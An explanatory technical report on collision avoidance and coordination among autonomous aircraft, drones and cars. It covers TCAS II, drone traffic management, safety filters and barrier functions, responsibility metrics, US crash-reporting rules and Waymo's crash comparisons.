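If the aircraft considers only its closest neighbour, it descends towards the other one. If it adds up the penalties, it climbs, and if it judges each action by its worst penalty, it stays level. None of these methods accounts for how the two neighbours will respond to each other. SISL's researchers also trained a neural network to correct the combined score, so the network has to learn only what the pairwise calculation misses.

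An advisory can also cause a secondary conflict. The FAA's early studies suggested that 90% of advisories would need altitude changes of less than 300 feet, so the risk of intruding on another aircraft's airspace seemed remote. In service, aircraft often changed altitude by much more and disrupted controllers' work, which was one reason for version 7.0. EUROCONTROL says that chains of advisories are still possible but rare, for example among aircraft circling in a holding pattern.

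### Drone flights planned before take-off

Controllers talking to pilots by radio could not manage thousands of small drones. Drone traffic management therefore tries to remove conflicts before the drones take off. Each operator tells a computer service which blocks of airspace its drone will use and when. The service compares this plan with those already on file and reports any overlap.

Suppose one drone has a corridor between 60 and 80 metres up from 10:00 to 10:04, and a second operator wants to cross it at 10:03. The second operator can leave two minutes later or cross at 100 metres. Usually the plan filed later has to change. In 2024 the FAA authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas using this kind of service.

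The service has time to check all the plans together, unlike TCAS II or a right-of-way rule. But strong wind can push a drone out of its block, and a rescue helicopter may arrive without having filed a plan. If the drones also depend on the service in flight, an outage could affect all of them at once, as apparently happened to Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan. Having several providers avoids dependence on one company, but their computers must then keep matching records of which plans are on file.

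The United States still has no final rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA proposed one, Part 108, in August 2025. A presidential order set a deadline of 1 February 2026 (DroneXL, 2026), which the FAA missed. The final version has been under White House review since 10 July, and Congress required it by 7 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA missed that deadline too, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

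Since January 2023, a European legal framework called U-space has let countries designate areas in which drones must use a set of digital services. These services authorise each flight after checking its plan against others, track drones, and supply information about nearby traffic and airspace restrictions. Countries had designated only a few areas by 2025, so there has been little chance to measure how well the services work in dense traffic.

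### Junctions and car-to-car radio

Road junctions already use two of the three methods. Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a traffic light is a central controller, and a stop sign or priority to the right is a fixed rule. They expect automated cars to eventually make both obsolete.

The best-known replacement for traffic lights is a reservation system developed by Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone. A car approaching a junction sends its expected arrival time, speed and route to a computer, which divides the junction into small squares. The computer rejects the request if the car would need a square at the same time as a car that already has a reservation. The car then slows down and sends another request, and it may not enter until it has a reservation.

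In simulations where every car was automated, giving each car a precise time to cross the junction greatly reduced delays because cars could pass through gaps in each other's traffic. Human drivers cannot keep to such precise times, so a junction with mixed traffic still needs lights. Later simulations showed little improvement over ordinary lights until about 90% of the cars were automated, so cities would have to pay for the system long before they saw much benefit.

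Radio between cars faces the same problem. If a share p of cars has compatible radios, both cars in a random encounter have one with probability p², so only 1% of encounters benefit when 10% of cars have radios, and a quarter benefit when half do. In a year-long American trial that began in Ann Arbor in 2012, around 2,800 vehicles exchanged their positions and speeds. The trial showed that equipment from different manufacturers could work together on public roads, but crashes between two equipped cars are so rare that a trial of that size could hardly reveal a change in the crash rate.

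The measured benefits are clearer when equipped cars travel together. In road tests published in 2014, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and Nissan drove four cars in a line. With ordinary adaptive cruise control, slowdowns grew, as in the tests described earlier. When the cars also shared their movements by radio, the slowdowns shrank, even though the cars followed more closely. This is good evidence that signals can stop waves of braking, but the four cars ran the same software, and the tests did not involve deciding which car should go first.

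### Neighbours who cannot take part

TCAS II works better in mixed traffic than car-to-car radio, which helps a car only if other cars have it too. TCAS II can issue an advisory against any aircraft whose transponder reports its altitude, even if that aircraft does not have TCAS II. EUROCONTROL says that fitting TCAS II cuts an aircraft's own risk of collision by a factor of more than three, however many other aircraft have it.

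The collision-avoidance system TCAS II provides no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet flew towards each other at the same altitude over Brazil. Both had TCAS II, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. As a result, the Boeing's system could not detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's own system was switched off. The aircraft collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died. The newer ACAS Xa warns the crew if the transponder stops unexpectedly.

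Small drones will make it routine for a collision-avoidance system to be unable to detect another aircraft. ACAS sXu is for drones that carry neither a transponder nor ADS-B, so an airliner's system cannot detect them. The drone alone must avoid the airliner, and it can coordinate only with other small drones. This is reasonable if the drone reliably detects the airliner, but nothing on the airliner can compensate if it does not.

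The American dispute over Part 108 is about who should bear this burden. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, with exceptions that include aircraft near airports, in the busier controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. According to AirData, a drone software company, more than half of the nearly 3,100 public comments addressed the right-of-way rules. The proposal gives pilots a reason to fit a transmitter, but pilots without one might have to avoid small drones they have little chance of seeing. Europe instead requires crewed aircraft in U-space areas to make their positions known electronically unless air traffic control is handling them.

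In the free-flight simulations, shared plans worked well when every aircraft took part. Where some nearby vehicles have human operators or don't transmit, a fixed rule is the safest foundation because everyone can follow it without communication equipment. Signals and central services can then improve on it for the vehicles that have them. Designers also need to decide in advance which instruction takes priority when the methods conflict, and ensure that a vehicle returns to the fixed rule if it loses radio contact or the central service.

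On the narrow street in Austin, a simple signal might have been enough. Each robotaxi could have broadcast a unique number, and the three companies could have agreed that the car with the lowest number goes first and the others make room. This would require a common radio standard and a check that the others have space to back up. It would fail if one of the three cars had a human driver, who would see two robotaxis reversing and not know why.

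## Can a safety filter keep several learned policies apart?

An agreed rule or signal helps only if the policy acts on it. A safety filter checks each action before the vehicle carries it out and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe action. Engineers can retrain the policy without verifying the filter again.

Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance, and they can apply it to a human pilot instead of a learned policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Avoiding other vehicles differs from avoiding the ground because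 they move and may have filters of their own.

A shield is a filter that a program computes from a formal specification, such as "never collide", and a model of the surroundings. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the program marks every collision as unsafe, then works backwards, marking each state from which the surroundings could cause a collision whatever the vehicle does. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. In one simulation, a delivery drone shared a grid with a second drone, and its shield was computed on the assumption that the second drone would do anything to hit it. The shielded drone never collided, even during training, and learned its task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed.

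Shields become hard to compute as the number of vehicles grows. On a grid of 100 cells, two drones have 10,000 combinations of positions and five have ten billion. The best current methods can handle billions of states, according to Könighofer and colleagues, but real applications may need far more.

### A margin that may shrink only so fast

A control barrier function avoids listing every state. It is a safety margin, h, which is positive when the vehicles are safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

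dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a fixed positive number. The margin can shrink no faster than γ times its current size, so this limit decreases as the margin gets smaller. At zero, the margin cannot shrink at all, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose two drones are flying straight at each other and must stay 10 m apart. The margin is the distance between them minus 10 m. Let γ be 0.5 per second, and suppose for now that the drones can change speed instantly. When they are 30 m apart, the margin is 20 m, so their closing speed may be at most 0.5 × 20 = 10 m/s. If each policy proposes 8 m/s, the closing speed would be 16 m/s, and the filters have to reduce it by 6 m/s.

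To share this correction, each drone can take a fixed half of the allowance, or both can calculate the pair of speeds that changes the two proposals least. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) uses the second method for cooperating vehicles.

| Proposed speeds | Fixed halves | Smallest overall change |
|---|---|---|
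| 8 and 8 m/s | 5 and 5 m/s | 5 and 5 m/s |
| 8 and 4 m/s | 5 and 4 m/s | 7 and 3 m/s |

In the second row, splitting the allowance into fixed halves slows the faster drone more than necessary, because the slower drone does not use all of its half. But the other method works only if each drone has access to the action proposed by the other's policy.

### Leaving room to brake

Real vehicles cannot change speed instantly, and a filter that ignores this may act too late. Suppose a car approaches a stopped car at 20 m/s, the margin is the gap between them, and γ is 1 per second. The filter allows 20 m/s until the gap shrinks to 20 m. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from that speed, so it hits the stopped car at about 32 km/h.

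*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) solves this by predicting further ahead. Its filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill after its next action, and the margin is the smallest clearance in that prediction. If the vehicles start with enough room, braking always remains a valid action and satisfies the conditions for all neighbours at once.

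The filter gives most of the allowance to whichever vehicle is approaching the other, such as the rear car in a lane, because a vehicle moving away needs little of it. In simulations based on recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout, policies with this filter had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'. The method requires the vehicle to be able to stop, so it would not work for an aeroplane.

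### A vehicle caught between two others

Filters that consider each neighbour separately can produce contradictory constraints when there are three vehicles. Suppose three drones fly in single file along a narrow corridor, again with γ = 0.5 and instant speed changes.

- The front drone has slowed to 2 m/s, and the middle drone's margin to it is 4 m. The middle drone may close that gap at 2 m/s, so it must fly at 4 m/s or less.
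- The rear drone is flying at 10 m/s, and its margin to the middle drone is 6 m. It may close that gap at 3 m/s, so the middle drone must fly at 7 m/s or more.

The middle drone can satisfy either condition but not both, and more powerful motors would not help, so the filter needs a fallback. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) uses one that allows breaches but gives each a large penalty that grows with the square of the breach's size. Here it would choose about 5.5 m/s, which breaks both limits by 1.5 m/s. Stopping the middle drone instead would protect the drone in front but increase the risk to the one behind.

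The contradiction disappears if the rear drone slows to 7 m/s, because the middle one can then fly at 4 m/s. In a single lane, making the rear vehicle responsible for keeping a safe distance, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does, produces this result. When vehicles cross from all directions, it is less clear how best to divide responsibility.

In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) calculate the division of responsibility that leaves the most constrained vehicle as much room as possible. They simulated 6 to 12 vehicles of differing power crossing a small square, with 160 runs for each method.

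| How the vehicles divide the duty | Steps with no valid action | Runs with a safety breach |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| By each vehicle's capability | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| By the calculated division | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

Even a filter that controlled all the vehicles centrally had no valid action in 5.6% of steps, so the calculated division left little room for improvement. But calculating the division requires one computer to know every vehicle's state, and 15% of runs still ended in a breach.

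Similar contradictions occur in open airspace. Choi and colleagues simulated three air taxis in positions from which any two could have avoided each other. All three manoeuvred to avoid a collision, but they still came too close. Researchers call such a position a "leaky corner". Finding these positions in advance requires analysing all three aircraft together, which quickly becomes impractical with more aircraft.

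### Training policies to avoid the contradictions

Choi and colleagues therefore train the policy to stay out of such positions and use a filter for the conflicts that remain. They first calculate a distance beyond which a neighbour cannot force a dangerous approach, whatever it does. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, this distance is 4,600 feet. If only one neighbour is inside it, the controlled vehicle can respond to that neighbour alone while the others keep clear. Training penalises the policy when two or more neighbours are inside this distance and getting closer.

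The filter then corrects the policy's action for the most urgent neighbour only. It is off for the first half of training. When it comes on, the required separation increases gradually from zero, because a strict filter from the start would stop the policy from exploring.

Three small Crazyflie drones flew through two shared waypoints to separate landing places. With the new policy, they finished in 12.95 seconds. With a policy trained without the filter, they took 25.29 seconds. The filter kept the drones apart, but this policy hadn't been trained with its corrections, and one drone had to go round again after the filter kept it away from the others at its first waypoint.

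In simulations with four drones, the number used in training, the new method did well, as did a policy that learned its own safety condition and a simpler barrier function. With eight drones, they were too close to each other in 9.1% of the recorded data under the learned condition and 8.8% under the simpler barrier, but never under the new method.

The air-taxi results are less clear. The researchers simulated busy routes around San Francisco Bay, with eight aircraft merging into one corridor or 16 flying on two crossing corridors. The aircraft could not fly slower than 60 knots. "Too close" means within 1,500 feet, a much greater distance than in a near mid-air collision.

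| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| Filter only | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both layouts. It also made close approaches much rarer in the merge, but at the crossing it was hardly safer than training with neither filter nor penalty. With only 25 runs per method, small differences are weak evidence. The remaining breaches are expected because the safety guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft.

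### Choosing a manoeuvre before filtering it

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) divides driving into two levels. At the upper level, a network chooses one of five manoeuvres: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lane left, or change lane right. At the lower level, a program calculates the steering and acceleration for that manoeuvre, subject to a barrier condition for each nearby car and the edges of the road. Training improves the choice of manoeuvre and adjusts the lower level, including how cautious the barrier conditions are.

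Tests of the method used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 15 to 40 cars at a time. The table shows the share of cars that reached their destinations without crashing or leaving the road.

| Road layout | Best of four methods without a filter | Two-level method |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 48% | 99% |
| Junction | 73% | 97% |
| Roundabout | 85% | 99% |
| Bottleneck | 75% | 99% |
| Toll gate | 11% | 99% |

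The four other methods only penalised collisions during training, so the table does not compare the two-level method with other filters. The table is good evidence that penalties alone are not enough. Making the penalties five or ten times larger did not raise the best result at the bottleneck.

Both levels contributed to the success rate. When the researchers kept the barrier conditions but chose manoeuvres at random, success fell to 68% at the roundabout and 65% at the bottleneck. When they replaced the lower level with a controller that had no barrier conditions, success fell to 14% at the junction and zero everywhere else.

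Ahmad and colleagues prove that the cars stay safe if they start in a safe state and satisfy every barrier condition at every step. The proof does not cover the case where no action satisfies all the conditions, which is the middle drone's situation.

### What the guarantee assumes

A filter's guarantee depends on accurate sensing. If the two drones flying at each other overestimate the distance between them by 4 m, their filters will let them come within 6 m instead of 10 m.

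The vehicle must also move as the filter's model predicts. The car that needed 25 m to stop from 20 m/s would need 40 m on a wet road where it could brake at only 5 m/s². Engineers can allow for a range of braking performance, but the filter must then intervene earlier.

Finally, the neighbours must also keep to their share of the allowance. Xu and colleagues assume that all vehicles cooperate and exchange their states and routes by radio without delay. Suppose one of the two drones has no filter and keeps flying at 8 m/s, while the other keeps to its half of the allowance. When they are 10 m apart, the filtered drone has stopped but the other is still approaching it.

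Choi and colleagues also describe a filter for uncooperative neighbours. It assumes that each neighbour will take the worst action available to it. If a neighbour could fly at up to 12 m/s, the controlled drone would have to back away at 2 m/s when the two were 30 m apart, even if the neighbour was hovering.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can also keep vehicles safe by bringing them to a halt. If the two drones can change only their speed, and both start 30 m apart and fly as fast as their filters allow, they slow down as they approach each other. After ten seconds they are about 10.13 m apart, each moving at 3 cm/s. Neither will ever get past the other, even though both filters are working correctly, so the policies still need a convention for who makes way.

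A stricter filter or training method can reduce progress without bringing vehicles to a standstill. Choi and colleagues trained their policy in nine ways. In a simulation with six drones and three waypoints each, the version that least often had several neighbours close together reached 1.74 waypoints on average. The version they proposed reached 2.42, but had several neighbours close together more than twice as often.

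Könighofer and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a single drone that had to fly past buildings in gusty wind. A shield that allowed no collision risk sent it on a long detour. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it take a shorter route between the buildings, and the drone learned faster with them than with no shield. However, these shields apply the limit separately at each step, so the risk over a whole flight can exceed the limit.

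## Which measures cover the controlled vehicle and its neighbours?

A safety filter can keep its own vehicle out of a collision by sending it into a neighbour's path, and most safety scores would record only the collision it avoided. Suppose a robotaxi company changes its driving policy to swerve around obstacles sooner. Crashes involving its cars fall from ten per million miles to six, a 40% drop. But the swerves make drivers in the next lane brake hard, and five times per million miles one of those drivers hits somebody else. Only a count that includes crashes among the neighbours would show that the total has risen from ten to eleven.

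### Time and distance between two vehicles

Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their present speed and path. When one car follows another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m behind one travelling at 10 m/s, has a time to collision of six seconds. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Font and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual calculation assumes a vehicle moves roughly along its own length. The calculation therefore suits following better than crossing. It also misses tailgating. If two cars are 2 m apart and both travelling at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite.

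When two road users' paths cross, post-encroachment time is the time between the first leaving the shared patch of road and the second entering it. If a car clears the middle of a junction at 4.0 seconds and a cyclist reaches it at 5.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. The number does not show whether the cyclist had to brake.

Researchers developed both time to collision and post-encroachment time around human perception and reaction times. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (Elayan and Kontar, 2026) points out that a short time to collision may therefore be less alarming for an automated car, and that post-encroachment time can be misleading when the road users had already settled who would go first. The point about time to collision is fair, but it applies only when the automated car has to react. If a robotaxi cuts in just ahead of a human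 driver, the human's reaction time is what matters.

Loss of separation, the usual measure in air traffic, can cover every aircraft because a simulator can easily check every pair. However, if the minimum distance is five nautical miles, a pass at 4.9 miles and a pass at 0.1 miles each add one to a simple count of losses.

All three measures give both vehicles in a pair the same value, so they cannot show which one caused the danger. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) discusses this problem for two robots on a head-on course, where either may be unaware of the other. It uses a responsibility score based on how close the robots are predicted to come. If they are due to collide and only one moves aside, that robot's movement accounts for the whole improvement.

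### Counting the near collisions that a system creates

The risk ratio, used earlier to compare speed changes with turns and climbs, is the number of near mid-air collisions with an avoidance system divided by the number without it.

| Near mid-air collisions | Number |
|---|---|
| Without the system | 100 |
| With the system: not prevented | 12 |
| With the system: new, involving the equipped aircraft | 3 |
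| With the system: new, among other aircraft | 5 |

The equipped aircraft has 15 near collisions instead of 100, so its risk ratio is 0.15. Three of the 15 are new, so 20% of its remaining risk is induced. If the engineers also count the five among other aircraft, the system-wide ratio is 20/100, or 0.20, and the induced share doubles to 40%.

This can change which system looks better. Suppose a rival system leaves 17 near collisions and creates no new ones. Its ratio is 0.17 under either way of counting. An airline that considers only its own aircraft would choose the system with 0.15, while a regulator responsible for everyone would choose the rival.

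Many simulated encounters contain only two aircraft, so near collisions between other aircraft cannot occur in them. The choice of encounters also affects the measured induced risk within a pair. The three new near collisions in the example come from the 9,900 encounters that would have been harmless. If the engineers save time by keeping all 100 dangerous encounters but only 900 of the harmless ones, they should expect about 0.3 new near collisions instead of three. Unless they correct for this, the ratio falls to about 0.12 and omits nearly all the induced risk.

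A system-wide ratio can make a useful system look almost useless when many near collisions are unrelated to it. If the airspace also has 900 such near collisions, the ratio becomes 920/1,000, or 0.92. The difference is 80 near collisions with or without those 900, so engineers should report the difference along with the ratio. The domino effect parameter also covers all the traffic, but it counts predicted conflicts, most of which never become near collisions.

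### How much room one vehicle leaves another

A vehicle can endanger a neighbour by taking away its safe options, even if nobody collides. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure this by counting. For the effect of vehicle i on vehicle j, the formula is:

feasible action-space reduction = (n_default − n_actual) / n_default

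Here n_actual is the number of actions that would have kept j out of a collision, given what everyone else did. n_default is the number of such actions j would have had if i had made its default move, the one everyone expects. A value of 1 means i left j with no safe action, and a negative value means i left j with more safe actions than the default move would have.

In the paper's smallest example, two agents share a lane divided into cells. Agent A has two free cells to its left, then the end of the lane. One free cell separates A from B, and B has plenty of room to its right. Each agent can stay or move up to four cells in either direction, and the default is to stay.

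| A's move | B's move | A's effect on B | B's effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One left | One right | (6 − 7)/6 = −0.17 | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 |
| One right | One right | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 |
| One right | One left (they collide) | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 | (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25 |

If A stays where it is, B has six safe moves: one cell left, staying put, and one to four cells right. If A moves into the cell between them, B can no longer move left and has five. In the collision, B's effect on A is larger than A's effect on B because A started with less room.

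The score depends heavily on the assumed default move. If both agents are expected to move two cells to the right, A's move of one cell to the right scores −0.25 instead of 0.17. This change of sign determines whether the move counts as pushy or courteous, so two companies that assume different defaults would blame each other for the same encounter.

George and colleagues also placed three agents at a junction, with one caught between an agent behind it and another crossing its path. When the agent behind chose its fastest move, the score for its effect on the middle agent rose from 0.3 to 0.7. The score stayed at 0.7 whether the middle agent was hit from behind, moved forward safely, or moved too far forward and collided with the crossing agent. In that last case the agent behind touched nobody, so a record of collisions would leave it out. Awkwardly, its score fell to 0.4 when the crossing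 agent stayed put, although the agent behind made the same move.

The measure covers a single moment, so a driver who created the danger ten seconds earlier may score zero. It also gives every action equal weight, so losing the chance to brake counts as much as losing the chance to speed up. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) replaced the grid with continuous motion in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. They compare the range of safe accelerations open to a vehicle, and suggest that the default could come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. But they give every vehicle the same range of accelerations, which is unrealistic for a lorry and a bicycle.

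Another gap appears when two vehicles block the same options. Each scores zero, because the other would still have been in the way if it had made its default move. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, give the example of a robot crossing a crowd. The robot and one pedestrian together took away two of another pedestrian's moves, but neither had any effect when considered alone. To measure the joint effect, they replace the moves of a whole group with defaults and count how many options return. This would be useful for a street blocked by two stopped robotaxis, one behind the other. It takes a lot of computation, though, because a vehicle with seven neighbours has 127 possible groups to check, and one with 20 has over a million.

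### Who could have prevented the crash?

Counterfactual responsibility for an outcome, such as a crash, depends on what each party could have done differently. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a strict definition, under which a party is responsible if one of its available actions would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In its example, a driver brakes for a yellow light and a lorry hits the car from behind. The lorry driver could not have prevented the crash once the car braked, but the car's driver could have prevented it by not braking. Under this definition, only the car's driver is responsible.

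Most people would blame the lorry driver for following too closely. The definition leads to the opposite answer because the example starts when the light changes, and the lorry was already too close by then. Anyone who applies counterfactual responsibility to a robotaxi crash therefore has to decide how long before the crash the analysis should start.

The strict definition can also leave nobody responsible. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two automated cars approaching a snowy junction. They will crash if neither brakes, but the first car has a 20% chance of being unable to stop and the second has a 60% chance. Suppose that they crash only if neither stops and that these chances are independent.

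| Who brakes | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100% |
| Only the second car | 60% |
| Only the first car | 20% |
| Both | 12% |

If neither car brakes, neither is responsible under the strict definition, because neither could have guaranteed safety. Comparing probabilities is more sensible. The first car could have cut the risk by 80 percentage points and the second by 40. Both are therefore responsible, but the first car, which has better grip, is more responsible for the same failure to brake.

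Engineers can apply the same idea to simulated crashes by replaying them. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a crash counts as preventable if it no longer happens when a standard braking model takes over the tested car and the other vehicle moves exactly as before. The tested car keeps to its original path, so the method misses crashes the car could have avoided only by swerving, and its count of preventable crashes is a minimum. The method also assumes the other driver would not have reacted to the change.

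Many driving studies use a much cruder rule. Cornelisse and colleagues, for example, counted a self-play policy's collision as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front at impact and the controlled car was moving towards it. The rule sensibly assigns no fault to a car that an inattentive driver hits from behind, but it also assigns none to a car that causes such a crash by braking for no reason.

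### Covering every direction and every pair

Measures based on a single line of approach work badly at junctions because traffic comes from all sides. Naidja and colleagues put an ellipse around each vehicle and measure how much two ellipses overlap. The ellipse reaches further ahead at higher speed. For a 4.5 m car with a two-second margin, it extends 32.25 m from the car's centre at 15 m/s and 2.25 m when the car is standing still. The method works at any angle, but it covers only one pair of vehicles at a time.

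Elayan and Kontar instead compare each gap with what is normal. They trained a network on recorded traffic in Washington, D.C. to predict the usual spacing between an automated vehicle and another road user, given their relative speed, the angle between them, the type of road user and the surroundings. Let P be the predicted proportion of similar encounters with more space than this one. The risk score is:

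M = log₁₀(ln 0.5 / ln P)

An encounter with typical spacing has P = 0.5 and a score of zero. If 99% of similar encounters have more space, the score is about 1.84, just below the researchers' threshold of 1.85 for extreme risk.

The score handles every direction, but it treats common behaviour as safe, so it would not flag tailgating on a road where everyone tailgates. The predictions were also off by 6.4 m on average, which is more than the gap in many near misses. The score covers only pairs that include the automated vehicle.

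Elayan and Kontar measured one effect on neighbours by dividing the following driver's acceleration by the automated vehicle's acceleration a moment earlier. If the automated vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² and the driver behind brakes at 3 m/s², the ratio is 1.5, which means the disturbance is growing. Most values were below 1, but some were far above it. The researchers put this measure in their "efficiency" score, even though they also have an "interaction" score, which covers only how smoothly the automated vehicle itself drives.

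Gao, Fadini and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Environment-Trajectory Co-Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Navigation*, propose a score for all the agents in an environment. They designed it for choosing where to place obstacles, such as warehouse shelves, but it can be applied to any set of recorded paths. The risk between two vehicles at distance d is:

risk = ε/(d + ε) if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

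The designer chooses τ, the distance beyond which there is no risk, and ε, which sets how quickly the risk falls with distance. Each vehicle's risk is the sum over all the others, averaged over time. The group's score is the average over vehicles, plus a similar term for obstacles.

Suppose ε is 1 m, τ is 6 m and there are no obstacles. Vehicle A is between B and C, 1 m from B and 7 m from C. A then moves to the middle, 4 m from each.

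| | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A moves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| After A moves | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.27 |

The group's score improves even though C, which did nothing, is worse off. A score that covers everyone can therefore hide a transfer of risk, so engineers should also report the change for each vehicle. The score also does not include speed, so two cars parked 1 m apart get the same risk score as two that pass 1 m apart at 50 km/h.

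Gao and colleagues prove that when two groups share a space, their combined risk is at least the sum of their separate risks. This fits the idea that testing fleets separately is not enough, but it follows mostly from how the risk is calculated. The combined total adds the risk between vehicles in different groups, and the proof assumes that every vehicle follows the same path whether or not the other group is present.

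### What American crash reports count

Companies in the United States must report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They count a vehicle as involved in a crash, even if it made no contact, when it contributed or is alleged to have contributed to another vehicle's impact by steering, braking, accelerating or "other operational performance". A crash is reportable only if the automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before it.

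| What happened | Report due |
|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag, tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days |
| Other crash with more than $1,000 of damage | The following month |
| Less damage, and the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | The following month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the automated one | None |
| Less damage, and the automated vehicle contributed without contact | None |
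| Standoff or blocked street without a collision | None |

The definition is broad, but it leaves out small crashes that matter to neighbours. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the driver behind taps its bumper, the company need not report it. The previous version of the order required companies to report every automated vehicle crash, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, so a fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 may only reflect the new threshold.

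A company can also report only the crashes it hears about. Complaints, lawsuits and news stories all count as notice, but if two drivers collide behind a robotaxi that has already driven on, perhaps nobody will connect the robotaxi to the crash. If the company does report the crash, it would probably explain what its car did in the written narrative, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists the narrative among three items that companies can ask to keep confidential. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so the public data give crash counts but not rates.

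NHTSA can still act on how a vehicle behaves around its neighbours. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, an automated driving company, after identifying 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars that changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, which the agency thought might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness". In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes or merge without yielding. NHTSA is also planning a rule on assessing automated vehicles, and a notice from the White House budget office, OMB, lists metrics for predicting and tracking safety among its aims.

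### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo said in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected from human drivers. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the comparison covers 271 million driverless miles and that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

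The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, described earlier, also found a lower overall crash rate for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Both comparisons count crashes involving a Waymo, so they include injuries to its neighbours as well as its passengers. They are much less informative about crashes a Waymo caused without touching anyone. Comparing those crashes fairly would require a count of the ones human drivers cause in the same way, but a driver who cuts in and leaves while two others collide is unlikely to appear in any record.

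Still, the missing crashes would cancel the benefit only if Waymo's cars had caused 841 more contactless injury crashes than human drivers do over the same distance, or about 4.5 for every injury crash they were in. Nothing in the public record suggests a number close to that. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed, and it could matter when comparing two robotaxi companies with similar crash rates.

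### When stopping counts as safe

Most of these measures give a standoff a perfect score. Two stopped cars have no closing speed, so their time to collision is infinite. Neither crosses the other's path, so there is no post-encroachment time. Gao and colleagues' score is zero as long as the cars stop further apart than τ. Some simulators remove stopped vehicles, as in the air-taxi experiment described earlier.

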